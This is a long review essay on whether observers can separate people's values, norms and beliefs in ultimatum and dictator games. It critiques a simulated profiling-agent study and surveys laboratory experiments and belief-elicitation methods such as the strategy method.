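The profiling agent calculates demands with the same formula the proposers use to make them. In physics and engineering, testing a method on data generated by the model it assumes is called an "inverse crime". Wirgin, in *The inverse crime*, attributes the term to Colton and Kress, who warned that such tests make it trivially easy to recover the right answer.

Wirgin defends these tests because they can reveal that a problem has more than one solution. Suppose we want to locate a flat mirror by reflecting a wave off it. Even if we know exactly how the reflection works, a measurement at one frequency fits infinitely many positions at regular intervals. A measurement at a second frequency can rule out the false positions, because only the true one fits both measurements. Varying the norm demand can likewise rule out false solutions for the simulated proposer.

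This defence supports the study's negative result. The profiling agent knows how the proposers make decisions, whereas the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs has to guess. If about 40% of proposers are still ambiguous, knowing how people make decisions is not enough to identify their values and norms. The exact percentage might not apply to people, because their circumstances may vary more than those of a simulated proposer whose norm has stopped changing.

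The positive results are less secure, because a program with the wrong formula can also find a unique answer. In one of Wirgin's examples, the true relationship includes a squared term, but the observer assumes a straight line. If the true quantity is 0.5 and the measurement is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.6, the observer concludes that the quantity is 0.6. That is the only answer that fits the straight line, but it is 20% too high.

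The same thing could happen in the ultimatum game. Suppose a woman cares only about money and ignores norms. She asks for 650 when the formula gives a norm demand of 600, because she fears that responders would refuse a higher demand. Later acceptances raise the norm demand to 700 and convince her that responders are more lenient than she thought, so she asks for 700. The profiling agent estimates her *vw* at 0.5 and her value demand at 700, which means a *di* of about 0.82. This estimate is essentially unique and fits both demands perfectly, but it implies that she cares about fairness and respects norms, which she doesn't. If the responder could no longer refuse, she would ask for all 1,000, while the profiling agent would still predict 700.

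More observations might expose the mistake, because her demands would probably stop fitting the formula. The researchers could also test for it by estimating the two numbers from the first ten rounds and predicting the other ten, but they don't describe such a test. A richer model might also help. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* gives another example, in which simulated gamblers slightly prefer the machine on the left. Including this preference in the model greatly improved the estimates of learning speed and consistency, which were poor without it. A model of human proposers might similarly need to include fear of refusal, even if the observer is interested only in values and norms.

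### Unexplained variation

Unlike people, simulated proposers never change their demands without a reason. Suppose a proposer has a value demand of 700 and a *vw* of 0.5, and the norm demand rises from 600 to 650. The formula gives demands of 650 and 675. If each demand can vary by up to 5 in either direction for no reason, the observer might see 645 and 680, or 655 and 670. The observer would infer a *vw* of 0.3 and a value demand of 750 from the first pair, and a *vw* of 0.7 and a value demand of 679 from the second.

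A variation of 5 on a pie of 1,000 is small for a person, yet it moves the estimated weight from mostly norms to mostly values. If the norm demand changed by 100, the same variation would leave the estimated weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Widely separated norms would therefore be even more useful with people than in the simulation. An observer would also need more observations to average out the variation, though the simulation doesn't show how many more.

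### From simulated proposers to people

The percentages also depend on the mix of proposers in the simulation. For example, if more proposers ignored their values, there would be fewer unique estimates. Mercuur and colleagues chose the mix to match average human demands and acceptance rates, but many combinations of individual values and norms could produce those averages. They recommend checking such settings against data on how values vary in the population and how many people act out of norms, and suggest interviewing players about their decisions. They add that it is unclear which real-life situation the ultimatum game represents, and that people may decide differently when the stakes are high and conditions are unstable.

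Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't transfer directly to other contexts, that they assume values are stable, and that they haven't tested the methods with people or in more complex settings. They suggest adding more values and the limits of human rationality to the model, and applying it to conflicts between values such as privacy and security.

The researchers recommend further play when the number of questions doesn't matter, and counterfactual questions when the observer can ask only a few. Further play starts from the most recent norm, which may suit people because short-term memory influences their decisions. The researchers say counterfactual questions could be very demanding, because a person has to remember what seemed normal earlier in the game. In the simulation, both kinds of question count as equally demanding and every answer is correct. If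 people often answer counterfactual questions wrongly, the fourfold advantage per question could disappear. The researchers propose using laboratory experiments or better models of human memory and thinking to test the third variant, in which the observer sets the norm.

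## Laboratory experiments that change the game to separate motives

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues knew the true values of their simulated proposers, but nobody knows a real person's. Experimenters therefore change one feature of the ultimatum game and see whether people behave differently. For example, if proposers offer half because they fear a refusal, they should offer less when responders can't refuse.

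### Removing the right to refuse

In the dictator game, the proposer divides the money and the other player has to take what is left. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared this game with the ultimatum game. When participants played for real money, offers in the two games differed significantly, so fairness alone can't explain what proposers do in the ultimatum game. Doubling the sum didn't change this result. The researchers couldn't replicate the ultimatum results with imaginary money, so answers to hypothetical questions may not match what people do when the stakes are real.

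Fear of refusal doesn't fully explain the offers either. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, report that 79% of Forsythe's dictators with 10 dollars left something for the other player, and 20% left half. The most common gift was 3 dollars. But each participant played only one game, so the comparison shows only how groups differ, not whether a particular proposer who offered half in the ultimatum game would also have shared as a dictator.

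Dictators may also give for reasons other than fairness. In 1994, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether dictators care what the experimenter thinks of them. Twelve dictators each received an envelope with ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of paper, and two others received envelopes with 20 slips and no money. Each dictator left ten items in the envelope, pocketed the rest in private and dropped the envelope into a common box, so the experimenter couldn't know who had left what. Two thirds left no money and fewer than 6% left half. Dictators also gave less when they had earned their role in a quiz and the instructions described them as sellers setting a price.

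In their own test, Bolton and colleagues found no evidence that being watched by the experimenter affects how much dictators give. They think differences in context, such as the wording of the instructions, explain why dictators gave more in some studies than in others. That explanation would fit a norm that applies only in certain situations better than a fixed taste for equal splits.

In a related game, the responder can refuse his own share, but his refusal doesn't reduce the proposer's share. Bolton and Zwick called it the impunity game and compared it in 1995 with two versions of the ultimatum game. Each version had ten proposers and ten responders, who played ten rounds with changing partners. Proposers had 4 dollars to divide and chose between an even split and an unequal one that gave the responder 0.20 to 1.80 dollars. The table shows how often proposers chose the unequal split and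 responders accepted it in the last five rounds.

| Does a refusal cost the proposer money? | Can the experimenter see who chose what? | Unequal split chosen and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | No | 46% |
| No | Yes | 100% |

Hiding the choices from the experimenter had much less effect than making refusals harmless, so the threat of refusal seems to have restrained proposers far more than the wish to make a good impression.

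Oddly, however, no proposer in the impunity game shared more than necessary, although most dictators do. Bolton and colleagues found that dictators decide how much to give out of the session's total, not out of the sum in each game. The unequal splits in the impunity game left the responder 1.80, 1.40, 1.00, 0.60 and 0.20 dollars, and players went through this sequence twice. A proposer who always chose the unequal split therefore still gave away a quarter of the money, not much less than the typical dictator. The simulated proposer judges the fairness of each round separately. If people instead judge the whole session, an observer who looks at single rounds could mistake someone who shares a fair amount for someone who never shares.

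Fear of refusal doesn't require careful calculation. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which Johnson and colleagues recorded what information players looked up while bargaining over several rounds. Players made early offers before looking up how much money would be available later, so they can't have reasoned backwards from the last round. A proposer may similarly avoid low offers out of habit, without estimating the odds of refusal.

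Refusals are as ambiguous as offers, because a responder may dislike unequal outcomes or want to punish the person who chose one. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a guide for economics teachers, combines a small ultimatum game with two dictator games to separate these motives, and also to distinguish a proposer's fear of refusal from her altruism. If the responder would rather get nothing than accept an unequal split that no proposer chose, he dislikes the inequality itself.

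### Changing the alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the offer the same and changed what else the proposer could have offered. In each game, the proposer could offer 2 of 10 points or choose one alternative. Whether responders accepted the offer of 2 depended strongly on the alternative.

| What the proposer could have offered instead of 2 | Responders who refused 2 |
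|---|---|
| 5 | 44% |
| 8 | 27% |
| Nothing else (she had no choice) | 18% |
| 0 | 9% |

A responder who cares only about how the money ends up would give the same answer in all four games. Most theories of fairness at the time predicted this, because they assumed that people dislike inequality however it comes about. But intentions can't be the whole explanation either, since 18% refused an unequal split that the proposer couldn't avoid. In the working paper that preceded the article, Falk and colleagues concluded that only theories that include both motives fit their data.

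A program that learns a responder's values from ordinary ultimatum games, where the proposer could always have offered half, would therefore overestimate how much he dislikes inequality. It might then predict that he would refuse an unequal split even when nobody could have offered him a better one.

People also seem to treat an exactly even split as special. *The relevance of equal splits* describes a version of Bolton and Zwick's small ultimatum game in which a nearly even split replaced the exactly even one. The nearly even split slightly favoured the proposer in one variant and the responder in another. Proposers made fewer fair offers than when they could divide the money exactly in half. This is hard to explain with the simulation's fairness formula, under which a demand for 510 out of 1,000 is still 98% fair. It makes more sense if people follow a rule such as "split it evenly" and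 feel less bound by it when they cannot follow it exactly.

In *Other-Regarding Preferences*, Halevy and Peters (2013) introduced a minimum offer instead of replacing an option. All the main theories can explain behaviour in the standard game, but they make different predictions about what happens when very low offers are impossible.

| What responders care about | Effect of the minimum on offers | Effect on how often responders accept a given offer |
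|---|---|---|
| How the money ends up | Those below the minimum rise to it; others stay the same | None |
| The proposer's intentions | Same or higher | Same or lower |
| What kind of person the proposer is | Lower | Higher |

The results fit the last row. A further treatment with a minimum close to zero did not support the simpler explanation that players had adjusted their expectations to the number they were shown.

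In Halevy and Peters's model, responders dislike dealing with proposers who mainly want money for themselves. Such proposers make higher offers because they have the most to lose from a refusal, while proposers who care less about money risk lower offers. An observer who took a high offer as a sign of generosity would therefore infer the opposite of the proposer's motive. But the experiment only tests how offers and acceptance change together. Halevy and Peters leave open which feelings cause the responders' dislike, and one could describe the same pattern in other psychological terms.

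### Changing what players know about the norm

To test the influence of norms directly, which none of these changes does, experimenters need to change what players believe others do or expect. Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), in *Behaving as expected*, did this by giving the two players different information about which offers the proposer could choose. The players' behaviour and judgments of fairness both depended on what they thought people should do in the situation. Proposers and responders largely agreed about which choices were fair.

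This is evidence against the idea that people always apply the same standard of fairness, but weaker evidence that proposers want to follow a norm for its own sake. When responders learn that a better offer was possible, they are more likely to refuse a bad one, so a proposer who cares only about money will also change her offer. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to change the norm in a game without refusals.

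Responders are easier to study in this respect, because they know exactly what they will get if they accept. In *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) told responders the average offer before they decided whether to accept their own. Refusals became more likely and offers rose, by about as much as when responders learned how much money the proposer was dividing. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike departures from a norm of equity, and that theories based on a dislike of income differences can't explain the results.

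The simulated responder also bases its idea of the norm on the average demand it has seen, so it can't represent how the spread of offers affects people. In another experiment, the average offer that responders expected influenced which offers they found acceptable, and the variation they expected influenced how strictly they applied that standard. Someone who has seen offers of 39, 40 and 41 may treat 38 differently from someone who has seen 20, 40 and 60, although both averages are 40.

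People's beliefs about a norm may also depend on what they want. In *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, Bicchieri and Chavez studied how people choose the interpretation of a norm that suits them best, and how they deliberately break a norm in private. They found a self-serving bias in beliefs about the norm of fairness. In the simulation, the norm demand depends only on responders' replies, so proposers that have seen the same replies have the same idea of the norm, whether they love money or fairness. If real proposers who love money persuade themselves that a low offer is normal, part of what looks like the influence of the norm comes from their values.

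### Measuring the norm separately

Economists have also tried to measure the norm without relying on the choices they want to explain. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber described a game to participants and asked them to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was. Participants earned money if their rating matched the most common one in their group, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would consider appropriate instead of their personal opinion.

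Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to explain how other people played. In one version of the dictator game, the dictator starts with 10 dollars and can give any of it away. In another, both players start with 5 dollars, and the dictator can either give or take money. The possible final amounts are the same, but people rated taking the other player's 5 dollars as less appropriate than giving nothing. Dictators were also less likely to leave the other player with nothing when this required taking money. Someone who cares only about the final amounts would behave the same in both versions. Fear of refusal can't explain the difference either, because the other player can't refuse the dictator's choice.

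Their model gives each action a utility of

u(*a*) = V(money from *a*) + γN(*a*),

where N is the average rating of the action and γ is how much the person cares about doing what others find appropriate. Measuring N separately removes one unknown, but the observer still has to estimate γ from choices. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, looked for a separate measure of this as well. Participants moved a figure across a screen with several red traffic lights. The instructions told them to wait for green, but waiting cost them money and nobody punished them for walking on. The researchers used the time people waited as a measure of their willingness to follow rules and compared it with how the same people played public good, trust and ultimatum games. People who waited longer also tended to treat others more generously, although there was nobody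 at the traffic lights to be fair to.

This supports the idea that people who share are partly following rules. It doesn't rule out a personal concern for fairness, because the same upbringing could make someone both obedient and fair. The ratings have a similar limitation. If nearly everyone values fairness, they will also rate fair actions as appropriate, so N will include that shared value. To separate the norm from the value, an observer needs cases where they conflict.

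### Changing the sums and prices

Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, left the rules alone and changed only the money. They had students play nine ultimatum games that differed in the total sum and in the price of giving. If *x* is the proposer's payoff and *y* the responder's, the proposer could choose among 13 splits that satisfy

*m* = *x* + *py*,

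where *m* is the sum and *p* is what it costs her to give the responder one dollar. Each student played both roles in every game and earned money from one game, drawn at random. The results cover the 83 students who filled in all of their forms.

When proposers had 24 dollars and each dollar they offered responders cost them a third of a dollar, they offered an average of 13.88 dollars, which cost them 19% of their money. When they had 72 dollars and each dollar offered cost them 3 dollars, they offered an average of 9.05 dollars, which cost them 38% of their money. An observer who saw one of these games could conclude that proposers are generous or stingy, depending on whether the observer looked at the amount offered or its cost to the proposers.

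Castillo and colleagues asked whether any stable preferences and beliefs could explain a proposer's nine choices. They assume that a person welcomes a change that gives everyone more money, as long as nobody else gains more than that person does, and that proposers know this about responders. So if both payoffs rise by the same amount, the proposer likes the new split better and thinks the responder is no more likely to refuse it.

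Under these assumptions, some pairs of choices contradict each other. Suppose a proposer has 36 dollars in a game where each dollar she gives costs her 1 dollar, and she keeps 28 and gives 8. In another game, she has 48 dollars and each dollar she gives costs her 2 dollars, and she keeps 18 and gives 15.

- In the game with 36 dollars, she could have kept 18 and given 15 with 3 dollars left over, enough to add 1.50 to each payoff. She chose 28 and 8 instead, so she must prefer it to 18 and 15.
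- In the game with 48 dollars, she could have kept 28 and given 8 with 4 dollars left over, enough to add 1.33 to each payoff. She chose 18 and 15 instead, so she must prefer it to 28 and 8.

Economists call the rule against such contradictions the generalized axiom of revealed preference. It also excludes longer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Sydney Afriat proved that if a person's choices satisfy this axiom, at least one utility function can explain all of them.

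Of the 83 proposers, 69 had no violations. Nine others had only tiny violations, which could have arisen because they had to choose among 13 splits instead of any amount. To check how easily someone could pass the test by chance, Castillo and colleagues simulated 50,000 players who chose at random. About 90% of them failed, with an average of 10.6 violations. When the simulated players instead drew their choices from those that real proposers had made in each game, 81% failed. So most proposers' offers were far more consistent than random choices would be.

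But systematic mistakes can be consistent. A proposer who always overestimates the risk of refusal will offer too much in every game, as many students did against Qi and colleagues' computer, but can still pass the test.

Passing also doesn't show whether a proposer cares about fairness. Suppose Clara cares only about money. She believes that responders always accept at least half of the payoffs, and that they accept a smaller share with a probability of twice that share. Diana is certain that responders accept every offer, but she enjoys the money less when the responder gets less than half. She then multiplies her payoff by twice the responder's share, and otherwise she values it in full. If they divide 36 dollars at a price of 1, offering 12 is worth 24 × 2/3 = 16 to both of them, and offering 18 is worth 18, so both prefer to offer half. Their choices are also identical for every other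 sum and price, so both pass the test. If responders couldn't refuse, Clara would keep everything and Diana would still offer half.

Afriat's theorem implies that some utility function fits Clara's choices, and the same function fits Diana's. It represents greed and fear in Clara's case and fairness in Diana's. Castillo and colleagues point out that even an infinite number of these games couldn't reveal a proposer's full preferences, because the observer never sees how she would choose if the same split had a different chance of acceptance.

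The test also assumes that the chance of acceptance depends only on the split. Falk and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since responders were much more likely to refuse the same 2 points when the proposer could have offered 5. A proposer who understands this may expect 8 dollars to offend a responder in one game but not in another. She could then fail the test even though her preferences are stable and her beliefs are correct.

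Castillo and colleagues also tested responders. Someone who accepts 8 dollars when the proposer gets 28 should also accept 10 when the proposer gets 29, because the responder's payoff rises by more than the proposer's. Each of the 83 students accepted or refused 117 possible offers. Of these students, 54 were completely consistent, and 90% had no more than five violations. But 31 of the consistent students accepted every offer, so their answers show only that no offer was bad enough for them to refuse.

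The researchers also applied a stricter test, under which someone who accepts a split must accept the same proportions of a smaller sum. Only the 31 students who accepted every offer passed. A responder who always insisted on a fixed percentage, such as 30%, would also have passed, so nobody who refused an offer used such a rule consistently. The simulated responders' value threshold is this kind of percentage, so it may work when the sum is always 1,000 but would probably fail to predict the same person's answers when the sum changes.

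### When fairness preferences change

All of these methods assume that a person's values stay the same while the experimenter changes the game, but values do change over years. *Bargaining by Children* (Harbaugh, Krause and Liday, 2003) studied participants aged seven to 18 in ultimatum and dictator games. Younger children made and accepted smaller ultimatum offers. Most of the change with age seemed to come from stronger preferences for fairness rather than greater bargaining skill.

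Preferences may also change within a single session. In a recent experiment, 200 people first accepted or refused offers ranging from 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They then made decisions on behalf of another responder, called the Teacher, and after each decision they learned what the Teacher would have preferred. For half of the participants, the Teacher disliked only offers that left him with less than the proposer, while for the other half he also disliked getting more. Finally, everyone responded to offers for themselves again.

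People rarely refuse an offer that gives them more than half, because refusing costs them a lot of money. But after learning from a Teacher who refused such offers, participants became more likely to refuse them too, and rated them as less fair than before. Refusals rose by an estimated 9 percentage points or so for an offer of 70 cents and about 12 for 90 cents, while the group whose Teacher accepted such offers showed no significant increase. Neither group became more likely to refuse even splits, so participants hadn't just learned to refuse all offers more often. In both groups, refusals of offers below half rose by 12 to 18 points.

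The researchers also compared several explanations of how participants learned. In the simplest, a participant learns separately for each offer whether the Teacher wants to accept it. In the explanation that fitted best, the participant works out how strongly the Teacher feels envy and guilt, using the formula

utility = own money − envy × (how far behind) − guilt × (how far ahead).

Suppose the Teacher's guilt is 2 and someone offers him 90 cents, which leaves the proposer with 10. He would be 80 cents ahead, so accepting is worth 90 − 2 × 80 = −70 to him, and he refuses. A participant who has worked out that his guilt is 2 can also predict that he will refuse 70 cents, because 70 − 2 × 40 = −10. So when people watch others, they seem to assume a formula and estimate its parameters, like the profiling agent.

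It is less clear that participants acquired a new value. They had just learned what the Teacher considers right, and may have followed that norm only for the rest of the session. A new value should last and also influence them in other situations, such as dividing money in a dictator game. The new offers came from the same kind of game, so they can't show whether participants had adopted a value or were temporarily following a norm.

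Either possibility is a problem for an observer who relies on the simulation's formula. Suppose a proposer weighs values and the norm equally. Her value demand is 700 and the norm demand is 600, so she asks for 650. She then meets several people who approve of high demands, which raises the norm demand to 700 but also makes her care more about wealth. Her value demand rises to 740, and she asks for 720. The observer assumes that only the norm has changed. Since her demand rose by 70 when the norm demand rose by 100, he estimates that she gives values a weight of 30% instead of 50%, and that her value demand is about 767, which is higher than it was before or after the meetings. His own questions could cause the same error if the replies he invents to change the norm also change what she values.

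## Asking people what they expect and what they would do

The proposers Clara and Diana made identical offers at every sum and price, but if an observer asked them how many responders out of 100 would accept a third of the payoffs, Clara would say 67 and Diana would say 100. Asking is easier than running another experiment, but it helps only if people's answers match the beliefs they act on and the choices they would actually make.

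### Preferences and beliefs behind one offer

Manski (2002) pointed out in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games of proposal* that an offer depends both on what the proposer wants and on how likely she thinks a refusal is, so choices alone can't separate the two. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), he illustrated this with six types of proposer. Three care only about their own earnings, and the other three care equally about both players' earnings and want to maximize their product. Within each group, each type has a different belief about acceptance. The table shows what each type offers when dividing 100 euros.

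| Believed chance of acceptance | Offer if she wants only money | Offer if she cares about both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for an even split | 25 | 50 |
| The offer divided by what she keeps, up to 100% | 50 | 50 |
| The same as the share she offers | 50 | 67 |

A selfish proposer with the third belief expects to earn 0.5 × 50 = 25 euros by offering half, and 0.4 × 60 = 24 by offering 40. Four of the six types offer an even split, so an observer who sees that offer learns very little about the proposer's preferences.

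In a second example, the pie is 1,000 and only three demands are possible. The first proposer cares only about money and expects responders to refuse high demands. The second is sure they will accept anything, but she loses 0.6 units of utility for each unit by which her share exceeds the responder's. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assigned the value 0.6 to 40% of people in a well-known 1999 model of fairness.

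| Demand | First proposer's believed chance of acceptance | Her expected earnings | Second proposer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 30% | 255 | 850 − 0.6 × 700 = 430 |
| 700 | 55% | 385 | 700 − 0.6 × 400 = 460 |
| 550 | 95% | 522.5 | 550 − 0.6 × 100 = 490 |

Both proposers demand 550. The observer can tell them apart by asking only how many responders out of 100 would accept a demand for 850. The first says 30 and the second says 100.

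But the two answers aren't equally informative about values. If a proposer expects no refusals and still asks for 550, she must lose more than 0.5 per unit of advantage, because otherwise she would ask for more. If she holds the first proposer's beliefs, she asks for 550 whether she loses 0, 0.6 or 2 per unit. Her fear of refusal is enough to explain the demand, though she may also care about fairness. To find out, the observer would have to ask another question, such as what she would do if responders couldn't refuse. Asking what proposers expect also doesn't show whether the second proposer dislikes being ahead because of her own values or because of a norm.

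Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. In the ultimatum game, for example, they assume that proposers know how often responders accept each offer. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* objects that participants would then already know what the researcher is trying to find out. Manski adds that people have to learn about the world from limited evidence, as economists do, and economists often disagree about what the evidence shows. In his example, if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

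Without the assumption, *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* can still place limits on how common each type is. Suppose Manski's six types are the only ones, and 20% of proposers offer 25, 70% offer 50 and 10% offer 67. Those who offer 25 must want only money and those who offer 67 must care about both players, but those who offer 50 could be either. The share of proposers who want only money is therefore between 20% and 90%, and observing more proposers wouldn't narrow this range.

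### A Dutch study that asked about beliefs

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, asked proposers in an ultimatum game what they expected. The 377 proposers and 335 responders came from an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. Proposers divided 1,000 points, worth 10 euros, and could offer 0, 150, 300, 450, 550, 700, 850 or 1,000 of them. The researchers left out the even split to make proposers choose between giving a little less than half and giving a little more.

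After making an offer, proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight possible offers or, in some cases, how many would reject each one. The researchers did not pay for accurate estimates, and they cite earlier studies in which such payments made no significant difference.

To infer preferences from these answers, they assumed that a player's utility is

own payoff − α₁ × *behind* − α₂ × *behind*² − β₁ × *ahead* − β₂ × *ahead*²,

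where α₁ and β₁ correspond to envy and guilt in the experiment with the Teacher. Someone who cares only about money has zero for all four numbers. The squared terms allow a player's dislike of inequality to grow faster or more slowly as the gap widens. A proposer multiplies the utility of each split by her own estimate of the chance that the responder will accept it. She then usually picks the offer with the highest result, but sometimes makes an error, as a Boltzmann-rational person does.

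Proposers' beliefs differed considerably from how responders behaved. The table compares the actual acceptance rates with the beliefs the researchers estimated for their reference group after correcting for the question's wording. Beliefs did not differ significantly between social groups. The last two columns show each chance of acceptance multiplied by what the proposer would keep.

| Offer | Actual acceptance | Estimated belief | Expected earnings, actual rates | Expected earnings, estimated beliefs |
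|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 11% | 50 | 107 |
| 150 | 15% | 31% | 128 | 264 |
| 300 | 32% | 42% | 224 | 293 |
| 450 | 93% | 54% | 512 | 299 |
| 550 | 91% | 59% | 410 | 265 |
| 700 | 68% | 49% | 204 | 147 |
| 850 | 58% | 44% | 87 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 34% | 0 | 0 |

Proposers were too optimistic about the chance that low offers would be accepted and much too pessimistic about nearly even ones. A proposer who cared only about money and knew the actual acceptance rates would have had a strong reason to offer 450. If she held the estimated beliefs instead, she would have expected to earn almost as much by offering 300, and not much less by offering 150. 39% of proposers offered 450 and 53% offered 550. The desire for money explains much less of this behaviour if we use proposers' estimated beliefs than if we assume that their beliefs were correct.

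Bellemare and colleagues also estimated a second model, in which every proposer knows the actual acceptance rates. Both models closely matched the overall pattern of offers in the ultimatum game. The first predicted that 40% of proposers would offer 450 and 51% would offer 550, and the second predicted 39% and 51%. This is an example of Manski's problem, because two very different accounts of what proposers want and believe explain their offers about equally well. But the second model did worse for proposers under 35. It predicted that 12% of them would offer 150, and fewer than 2% did.

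The dictator game, which other members of the panel had played, provided a clearer test. Beliefs about refusal don't matter in that game, so to predict choices in it, the researchers used the preferences they had estimated from the ultimatum game and set the chance of acceptance to 100%. The second model's predictions come from the study's online appendix, *Supplement to “Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population”*.

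| Amount given | Actual dictators | Model with stated beliefs | Model with accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 67% |
| 150 | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| 300 | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| 450 | 51% | 44% | 2% |
| 550 | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| 700 or more | 4% | 3% | 2% |

The second model probably failed because it explained the proposers' generosity incorrectly. At the actual acceptance rates, offering 550 instead of 450 reduces a proposer's earnings by 102 points on average, compared with only 34 at the estimated beliefs. Explaining why so many proposers offered 550 therefore requires a stronger dislike of being ahead in the second model, where the average β₁ is 3.12, compared with 1.31 in the first. But the second model's β₂ is negative, so this dislike weakens as the gap grows. The model therefore predicts that many proposers would take everything when responders can no longer refuse. The estimate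 of β₂ is imprecise, perhaps because the choices of proposers who expect nearly every offer of zero to be rejected reveal little about how they would feel if one were accepted.

The first model also distinguishes people who make similar offers for different reasons. In its simulations, young, highly educated men and older, less educated men both make mostly near-even offers in the ultimatum game. The young men do this mainly because they fear refusal, while the older men dislike having more than the other player. The young men give less in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse.

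These results are about groups. The dictators were different people from the proposers, so the test can't show whether the researchers correctly identified any one person's motives. The researchers also can't separate all the motives behind a preference. Some participants may have wanted to avoid wasting money, and the researchers point out that their four numbers would include the effect of this motive. Other theories of fairness might fit the data equally well.

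### Whether stated beliefs are reliable

Proposers who estimated how many people would accept an offer gave lower acceptance rates than those who estimated how many would reject it. The model's estimate of this gap was about 28 percentage points for an offer of 150, but only 6 points for an offer of 450. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the belief a proposer acts on lies halfway between the rates implied by the two wordings. They needed some such assumption to remove the effect of the wording, but had no direct evidence for this one.

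Individual answers were noisy as well. In the model, lasting differences between optimistic and pessimistic proposers account for 36% of the unexplained variation in stated beliefs. The rest comes from reporting errors, which have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. One question would usually distinguish a proposer who expects 30 acceptances out of 100 from one who expects 100, but it would often fail to distinguish 40 from 60. Some answers of 50 may only mean that the proposer had no idea. Manski cites research suggesting that people sometimes use 50% this way, and he proposes letting them give a range, such as 30 to 70%.

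The order of the questions matters too. Bellemare and colleagues asked about beliefs last, so that thinking about refusals would not affect the offers. But a proposer who has just given away 550 points may justify her offer by saying that responders would have refused a smaller one. Beliefs and preferences may also be connected because people often expect others to feel as they do. The researchers found a correlation between proposers' optimism and their dislike of being behind, and allowed for it in their estimates. If they had treated beliefs as independent of preferences, they could have mistaken one for the other.

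Stated beliefs can help explain a person's actions even when they are inaccurate. Manski describes an American survey in which men put the chance of a burglary in the next year at 16% on average, while only 5% of the men interviewed a year later reported one. An observer who knows that a man overestimates the risk will understand why he may buy a better lock. This requires that people act on the beliefs they report, which Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter tested in 2002 with pairs of players who made repeated, simultaneous choices. The players' choices were more often the best response to the beliefs they stated than to beliefs that a researcher would infer from their opponents' past moves.

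### Choosing a reply to every offer in advance

Before learning what the proposer had offered, the Dutch responders said whether they would accept or reject each of the eight possible offers. The researchers then paired each responder with a proposer and carried out the responder's answer to the actual offer. Economists call this procedure the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. It amounts to a list of conditional questions, and any of the answers may decide what both players earn.

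The method reveals choices that an observer would rarely see in live play. Of the responders, 53% accepted every offer above some minimum. Another 43% rejected high offers as well as low ones, and the largest group within that 43% accepted only 450 and 550. Only 2.4% of proposers offered 700 or more, so in live play about eight of the 335 responders would have had such an offer to reject. The answers also differed strongly with age. Among responders under 35, 87% would accept an offer of the whole sum, compared with only 31% of those over 54.

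Another advantage is that researchers can compare one person's replies to a low and a high offer, as *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* explains. In live play, they would have to compare different people who received different offers.

The drawback is that people may not do what they said they would. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviewed 29 comparisons of advance and live decisions, 16 of which found no difference. It also found that people were significantly more likely to punish others in live play. This matters for the ultimatum game, where rejecting a low offer is a form of punishment. A responder may calmly say she would accept 300 points, then reject them when someone actually offers so little.

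One might also expect the opposite, because rejecting an offer in advance costs the responder less on average than rejecting it live. Rejecting a live offer of 300 points costs her 300 points. If she rejects it in advance, she loses those points only if the proposer turns out to have made that offer, which 4% of Dutch proposers did, so she loses about 13 points on average. Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger make a related theoretical objection in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*. If players state their strategies simultaneously, a responder never faces an actual offer, so game theorists can no longer dismiss her threat to reject an offer as not credible.

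It is unclear from the evidence which effect is stronger. A meta-analysis of 33 studies of games in which people share losses instead of gains found that responders demanded more when they answered in advance. Another meta-analysis, of ordinary ultimatum games, estimated that proposers offer 1.4 percentage points more under the strategy method, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the method may have no effect on offers. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* compared the two procedures online with more than 8,000 participants in several simple games, including a small ultimatum game. The strategy method did not appear to change the preferences of the players who moved second.

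Advance answers therefore seem a reasonable guide to how people treat different offers, but the rejection rates they give may be wrong. An observer who wants to measure a responder's willingness to punish should check some of her answers against her choices in live play.

### Questions about the future and about the past

In the simulation by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, both the question about the next demand and the counterfactual questions about past replies get perfect answers. People have to do different things to answer the two kinds of question.

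| Question | What the person has to do | Can her pay depend on the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How many responders out of 100 would accept this offer? | Report a belief | Yes, if the observer checks it against real replies |
| What will you do if he offers 300? | Choose in advance | Yes, if he makes that offer |
| What will you demand next? | Choose now | Yes, if the next round is real |
| What would you demand if he had refused in round 3? | Remember the game and imagine it differently | No, because nobody can see what she would have done |

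People's answers to hypothetical questions may show the general form of their preferences but not how much they would actually give up. In 1989, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked students hypothetical questions and found that their dislike of getting less than someone else grew with the gap, but more and more slowly. Bellemare and colleagues found the same pattern with real money and a broader group of people. But Forsythe and colleagues could not replicate their ultimatum game results with imaginary money.

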